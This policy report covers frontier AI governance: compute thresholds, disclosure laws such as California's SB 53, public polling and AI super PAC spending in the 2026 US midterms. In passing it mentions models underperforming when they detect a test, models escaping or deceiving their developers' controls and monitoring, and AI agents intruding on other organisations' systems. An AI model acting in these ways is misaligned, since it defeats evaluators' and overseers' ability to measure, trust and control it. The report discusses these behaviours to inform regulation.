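# Policy demands for governing frontier AI: transparency, safety standards, government capacity and international coalitions

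## What is frontier AI, and what could a movement demand?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software, analyse data and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems mostly did a single job. Developers are the companies that train frontier models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Which models count as frontier changes from month to month, so a law has to define the models it covers by some property they share rather than list them.

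Governments take an interest because such models could cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, groups the risks into three kinds: malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, which range from invented facts to systems operating outside anyone's control; and wider social effects, such as lost jobs. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may choose the wrong rule if it acts early but may leave people exposed while it waits for proof. Developers hold much of the evidence that would ease this dilemma.

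A democratic movement here means citizens organising within a democracy to change what their government does. The term does not refer to the US Democratic Party, and such a movement could equally arise in Britain, Germany or Japan. It has no direct control over AI developers. Its members vote, lobby, sue and demonstrate to win government action, such as a statute, a budget or a treaty. People inside the industry can take part too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

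### From training run to release

A company building a new model begins by collecting text, images and code, mostly from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Outsiders learn little about this step, but the contents of the data matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Even at this early stage, a government could require the company to describe its data and filters to a regulator.

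The next stage is pre-training. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. An outsider may notice the data centre and its electricity use, but the training run leaves no public trace unless the company announces it.

Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, under which a law applies to a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach that total. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can work out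 before training starts whether the law will cover the model.

However, computing power is only a proxy for capability, and it has become a less reliable one. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that this count includes the later stages of training and described the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. One reply argued that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. Even so, a threshold at that level misses models that most people would place at the frontier. Developers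 can also get better results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count.

After pre-training, the company refines the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Some evaluations are exam-like question sets; in others, people pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under a typical clause, if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds certain safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in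 what the company does when a model crosses a threshold.

The public sees only what the company chooses, or is legally required, to publish about the testing. A government could specify the tests or run them itself, but the results would still not be fully reliable, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and sometimes underperform when tested.

A company's own staff usually use a model before any customer does. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of its AI development to AI. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, and it could be well under way before anything reaches the market.

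Outsiders see least of a model while its developer is using it internally, before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the problem, concluded that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A rule that applies only at release comes too late if the model has already been stolen or has escaped its operators' control. A government could require developers to give notice when internal use begins, or to report periodically on the risks. California requires periodic reports, but its public-records law does not cover them.

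When the company releases a model, it can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, repair the model and withdraw it. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models are valuable to researchers and to firms that could never afford to train their own. But nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and they run on machines that the developer does not monitor.

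The strongest power a government could hold at this point is licensing, which bars a model's release or use until a regulator approves it. A licence could also be required earlier, for internal use. The timing matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because no one can change or withdraw every copy once the weights are published. A government could still order changes to a hosted model or its withdrawal after release, when researchers, journalists and ordinary users have also begun finding faults in it.

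### Why developers know more than the public or the state

Part of the gap is due to ordinary commercial secrecy. A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but it has reasons not to share this information. Some of these reasons are good, since a detailed account of a model's weak points would help attackers as well as regulators. Disclosure proposals therefore often call for a public summary and a fuller version for officials.

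The gap persists because universities cannot afford to check a developer's account by building the model again. In many fields a sceptical scientist can repeat an experiment, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

AI companies also have models that outsiders have never used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, included charts of the company's progress since 2023. They end with three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the last scores well above Anthropic's best public model. The charts showed the public how capable the August model was about four months after its date. Kaplan was responding to a similar curve that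 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published for OpenAI two weeks before, and no law prompted the disclosure.

Anthropic has itself written that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Its proposed remedy, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. These numbers are useful, but the company chose and calculated them itself and can stop publishing them at any time. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

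Even full disclosure would leave some of the public's questions about frontier AI unanswered, because nobody knows the answers. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often cannot trace why it produced a particular output.

### Four demands

A minister can accept the slogan "Make AI safe" without doing anything. A demand is hard to evade when it specifies who must act, what they must do, who checks that they have done it, and what happens if they fail. The table sets out the four main demands in this form.

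| Demand | Who must act | What they must do | Who checks | What follows if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers | Report test results, safety frameworks, internal use and serious incidents | A government agency or an independent assessor, with help from whistleblowers | Fines and orders to correct the record |
| Safety standards | Developers | Meet fixed requirements for testing, security and control | A regulator, or assessors it approves | Fines, a delayed release, or refusal of a licence |
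| Government capacity | Legislatures and ministries | Pay for expert staff and computing power, and grant legal access to models | Public auditors, legislative committees and the press | Criticism, lost votes, and laws that exist only on paper |
| International coalitions | National governments | Adopt common rules and press the leading countries and companies to accept them | Other members, or joint inspectors | Loss of market access, chips or other benefits |

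Disclosure is the easiest demand for a developer to meet, which helps to explain why legislators have gone furthest with it. A law still has to specify what developers must disclose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on the capabilities of the models they use internally, what they use them for, the safety measures around them, and who inside the company is in charge. A disclosure law is easiest to weaken in its provisions for checking, since an unverified report leaves readers relying largely on the developer's word. Illinois's law requires a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

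A safety standard goes further than a disclosure rule, which a developer can satisfy by accurately reporting that its model is dangerous. Under a standard, the developer would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. The standard must define what counts as safe enough, which is difficult because current evaluations are weak.

The third demand, for state capacity, puts the duty on the state. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which for frontier AI means staff, money, access to models and legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test frontier models, are the obvious places to build it. Courts don't normally fine a parliament for underfunding a testing institute, so the penalty has to be political, and a movement that wins this demand has to campaign for it again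 at every budget.

Coalitions matter most to people in countries where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Canada, for example, cannot license a model that a Californian company uses only in California, but it may still have leverage. Leverage is anything a country or coalition can grant or withhold to influence what a developer or another state does, such as access to a large market. Middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with significant economic or technical weight) would have more leverage if they acted together.

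### How the demands depend on one another

Suppose the San Francisco company files a 300-page risk assessment with a state office where no one has ever tested a model. The company has complied, but the public is no safer. To make use of disclosures, a government needs paid staff who have access and can spot a missing test or an implausible result. Standards depend on these staff even more, because a regulator that cannot run or judge an evaluation has to accept the developer's word that the model passed. Expert staff also need a right to information, because without it they will spend their time studying models that everyone else can already use.

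In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and research on more capable models. An independent auditor would verify the figures. Only after that could a limit on capabilities research take effect, because it would otherwise rely on unaudited figures from the companies it restrains. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think that year would probably not be enough by itself and would use it to set up something more durable.

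How well national rules work also depends on what other countries do. Firms can move to avoid stricter rules, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage, and people can download open-weight models developed abroad. This doesn't mean a country must wait for a treaty. Lifland and colleagues, whose earlier plan put international coordination first, now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it. A government that already runs a working inspection system has something specific to offer other countries and knows what compliance costs.

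The dependencies among these demands do not determine which should come first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as the first step, because standard reports build up the evidence that later regulation needs. That works if someone reads the reports and if the evidence is available before dangerous models appear.

### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The federal government has only a voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Several strong bills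 are in committee in Congress, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports, but any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced. The European Union has binding rules, which its Commission has been able to enforce against developers since August.

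## Does the public want this, and do voters change what legislators do?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI companies to meet safety rules. But legislators can ignore a majority fairly safely if its members vote for other reasons, so the issue's salience, meaning how much it decides votes, also matters. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided the first real evidence about salience.

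### What Americans tell pollsters

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, after several months in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Almost anyone can favour "guardrails" because the word is vague. Quinnipiac also asked a more useful question, about requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported and 9% opposed.

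In the same survey, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving too fast, and their questions vary enough to test how much wording affects the answers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls.

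| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
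| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac ran their polls about a week apart and each offered four answers, but support for stopping or slowing down was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop or slow down and a point at which the restraint would end, while CBS asked only about speed. Most of the gap comes from the strictest answer, that companies should stop, which 30% chose in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

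Poll wording matters most among Republicans. Majorities of them told Fox, AP-NORC and The Economist that AI is moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats. Some Republicans evidently dislike the pace of AI but don't want companies to slow down.

Most voters still favor caution when a survey question mentions competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox survey, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. People can also want AI development to slow down and still think they should learn to use the technology. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's digest of other people's polls, cites an Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow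 down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it.

Question wording can shift the results by about 20 points, but it has not produced a majority for the current pace of AI development or a faster one. None of these questions included a personal cost, such as more expensive software or a smaller pension fund, and support for slowing down would probably be lower if they had.

The public is less sure who should do the regulating. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This doubt could support a movement's case for expert staff in government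 or its opponents' case that regulation is hopeless.

People outside the United States are generally less worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Americans were among the most worried, at 50%, and South Koreans among the least, at 16%. Pew's question covered everyday AI, so it is a poor guide to opinion on frontier models. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a coalition around European rules.

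### How much AI decides votes

Estimates of AI's importance to midterm voters range from 1% to 56%. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, put AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

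Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues a major factor but rank only one first. NBC also combined AI with data centres, and data centres worry many people who have never thought about frontier models. For a legislator, Buchanan's number is the better guide to how many people will vote on AI alone, and NBC's is the better guide to how many will hold AI against a candidate who is already in trouble for something else.

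In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which 81% of voters thought it at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. That question is easy to agree with, and concern about jobs may explain much of the support.

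### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI spending. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. One network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The other, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections.

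Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and their advertisements can send conflicting messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Published totals for the money differ by a factor of five. Three of the figures in the table come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

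| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Spending on candidates by all AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors |
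| $250 million | White | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |

White attributes $170 million of the largest total to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. So AI super PACs spent between $70 million and $80 million on candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's figure is higher because it counts what donors gave rather than what the PACs spent. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election, and Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit could not go to campaigns.

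Opponents of regulation spent less than half of this money. By Gage's count, Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million, while groups that favour tougher treatment of the industry spent $44.4 million.

The most expensive fight took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Bores lost despite having more outside money in support, about $15 million from Public First. The result doesn't show that the industry can end the career of anyone who regulates it, since money didn't decide the race and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. It is harder to know what other legislators learned from the race, but some may remember only the $8 million spent against Bores when they weigh an AI bill.

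Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive races, and all of them lost. Its largest expense in those races was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

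Its candidates did well in safe seats, as almost any candidate would. White describes the same habit of backing favourites in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI super PACs copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing favourites rewards friends of the industry and produces a high success rate, but legislators worried about their seats can't tell from that rate whether the network could beat them.

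The other side's record also needs to be read with care. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two groups with a more populist message, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, counted 11 targets between them, and all were defeated. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, most of them Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

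PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) suggests how much a group's success depended on which party it backed. Only 3% of the $345 million that SLF PAC, the main Republican Senate group, spent in decided races went to the winning side, compared with 100% of the $281 million spent by its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance could therefore have chosen their targets for almost any reason and done well.

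One House race in Florida helps separate voters' party preference from their views on AI policy. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. If voters had been choosing candidates by their position on AI safety, the Republicans Public First backed should have done somewhat better than other Republicans in the Democratic wave, and there is little sign that they did.

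Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI did hurt candidates, since 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records that favoured the industry. But if most House Republicans have such records, most of the losers would have them too, even if AI had no effect on the results.

### Data centres or frontier AI?

The clearest evidence came from local votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the side opposing development won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. No candidate's party directly affected these results. The votes are not a national sample, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project. National polls also found opposition, however.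 Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of those who voted were opposed.

Sceptics say this has very little to do with frontier AI, because people voted against noise, lost farmland and higher bills. One poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* supports them. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of respondents, the risk of blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%. Only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy bills. A voter with these concerns might be satisfied if the developer built its own power station, and rejecting a project does nothing to make the next model safer.

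Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, takes the opposite view and argues that voters want a pause on AI itself. Krueger is an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, and so has an interest in that reading. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, offers some support, reporting an October study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. But the survey result doesn't establish how people would vote on superintelligence, and no ballot measure gave them that choice.

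Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, offered a third explanation at a Newsweek event. The voters he heard from felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, but they weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done. If Mamo is right, data centres are the visible part of the AI industry, and a movement could direct some of the same anger towards frontier developers, but it would have to persuade people to make that connection. The data centre votes are good evidence that people will vote against the industry when it affects them at home, but weak evidence that they want licensing or independent testing.

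A movement that ties frontier safety to the fight over data centres may gain voters but lose the Republican legislators it needs. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1, the most sceptical of AI, to 5, the most enthusiastic. The two parties' averages were close on safety, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

### Who makes up the movement

The people asking for rules on AI have different complaints. AI safety groups fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want binding rules on frontier developers, backed by both parties. Civil-rights groups and AI ethics researchers are more concerned with current harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, and some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction. Unions want to protect jobs and give workers a say in how employers use AI. Many churches worry about AI's effect on human dignity and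 relationships. Populists on the left object mainly to who controls the technology, while those on the right distrust Big Tech and have joined the opposition to data centres.

These groups came closest to a common position in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the declaration's 34 principles, grouped under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, helped coordinate the declaration. Signatories included the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.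 The institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign that month, aimed at voters in five states.

The declaration called for some specific measures, including labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A legislator can use it to show that Bannon and a teachers' union agree on something. But people can endorse a principle such as "keep humans in charge" and still disagree about harder choices, including whether a federal agency should license models and whether Washington should override the states.

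The sharpest disagreement inside the movement is about money. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", while Public First relies on people and companies in the industry, most of all Anthropic. Populists see a developer that pays for campaigns about its own regulation as part of the problem. AI safety groups can reply that few other donors would have matched Leading the Future's spending. Guardrails Alliance itself draws on AI-industry employees as well as teachers' unions. The groups also differ over parties. Public First tries to keep allies in both, whereas the left-wing populists want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. After the Republican losses, the left-wing approach will look better to many Democratic donors, but it offers very little to Bannon's followers.

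Campaigns elsewhere depend less on election spending. In Britain, the group ControlAI has mainly briefed members of Parliament, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers in several countries and protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. These campaigns are small, but a few dozen persistent people can make considerable progress on an issue where most legislators have not yet taken a side.

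### Have legislators moved?

Two House Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are forming an AI safety caucus with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which Newsweek describes as the first to focus on the risks of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause on advanced AI, says colleagues are beginning to take AI seriously after an election in which it became a major issue.

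Joining a caucus takes little effort, and a caucus has no power to pass legislation. The election was also not the only influence, since the summer's security incidents and the warnings from AI executives came first. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before the data centre votes and before any AI super PAC had been tested in a general election. Legislators can evidently regulate frontier AI when few people are voting on it, although lobbyists also meet less resistance when an issue gets little public attention.

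The campaigns are better evidence that voters have some influence, because candidates and donors can lose votes or money when they misjudge the public. Democratic candidates attacked the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation, and Annie Andrews built advertisements around Graham's support for a data centre and won in South Carolina. The AI networks cut back in the contests that would decide control of Congress. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

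The outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie still doubts that Congress will act against its donors, and argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. The midterms weaken part of that argument, since the industry's money did badly wherever a race was close. But a donor with a poor election record can still get a meeting. Most members of Congress also hold safe seats, where they worry more about a primary challenger backed by $8 million than about the general election. Leading the Future says it is already preparing for 2028.

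## What must developers disclose, and what has disclosure achieved?

California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group prepared for the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, but it gives public bodies some power to check.

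### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) covers very few companies. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained such a model before it had many customers would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each release. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up would risk little by ignoring these duties.

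A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The statute sets no minimum standards for any of this, so the company chooses the danger levels and the safeguards. It can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

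Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

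When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include this in the system card, a document on capabilities and testing that most developers already publish with a new model. The duty begins when the company makes the model available to others, so a model used only by its own staff needs no report.

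A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the Office must keep them confidential.

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

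- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

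A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report as required, makes a misleading statement about its safety practices, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and citizens' groups can't sue under this law.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems, since the state would otherwise learn little from a developer that ignored or hid them. A covered employee may report a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must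 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's new whistleblower protection is weak because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on a product team who notices a dangerous shortcut probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, a company can do something dangerous without violating it. The new protection also doesn't cover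 talking to a journalist.

"Illusion" still seems too strong a word. Safety staff are the people most likely to see the evidence, and having the burden of proof fall on the company would help them in court. They can also raise concerns about any general-purpose model their company develops, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. New York and Illinois follow California in requiring this. The European Union relies more on documents that only the regulator sees.

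| Law | What developers must produce | Main differences from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework and incident reports to the state | 72 hours to report an incident; an oversight office within the state's financial regulator; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A public safety framework and incident reports to the state | A yearly audit by an independent third party |
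| The EU's AI Act | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports | A threshold of 10^25 operations; most documents go to the European Commission and stay private; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European approach lets officials ask for details that no company would publish. But a journalist in Paris can't read the documentation that a developer gives the European Commission, though she can read the less detailed documents that the same developer posts online to comply with Californian law. A citizens' movement needs some public documents to tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

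New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to act while an incident is still going on, but it also makes first reports less complete. It helps only if the event counts as an incident, which was the problem in California in 2026.

### Which models does the threshold catch?

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how much computing power it used, so outsiders have to estimate whether the law covers a model. The usual formula is:

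training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those go into the formula.

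The developers of GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 published the figures for those models. The figures for Claude Opus 4 are guesses Vladimir Nesov made in a reply to backslashN after Anthropic's disclosure in December.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
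| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov's earlier guess | 650 billion | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov's revised guess | 450 billion | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best open-weight models when it came out, but its training compute fell short of the threshold by a factor of 30. The threshold does seem to cover some models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, although outside estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov's guess about Opus 4, for example, fell by a factor of four in a day, from well above the threshold to somewhat below it.

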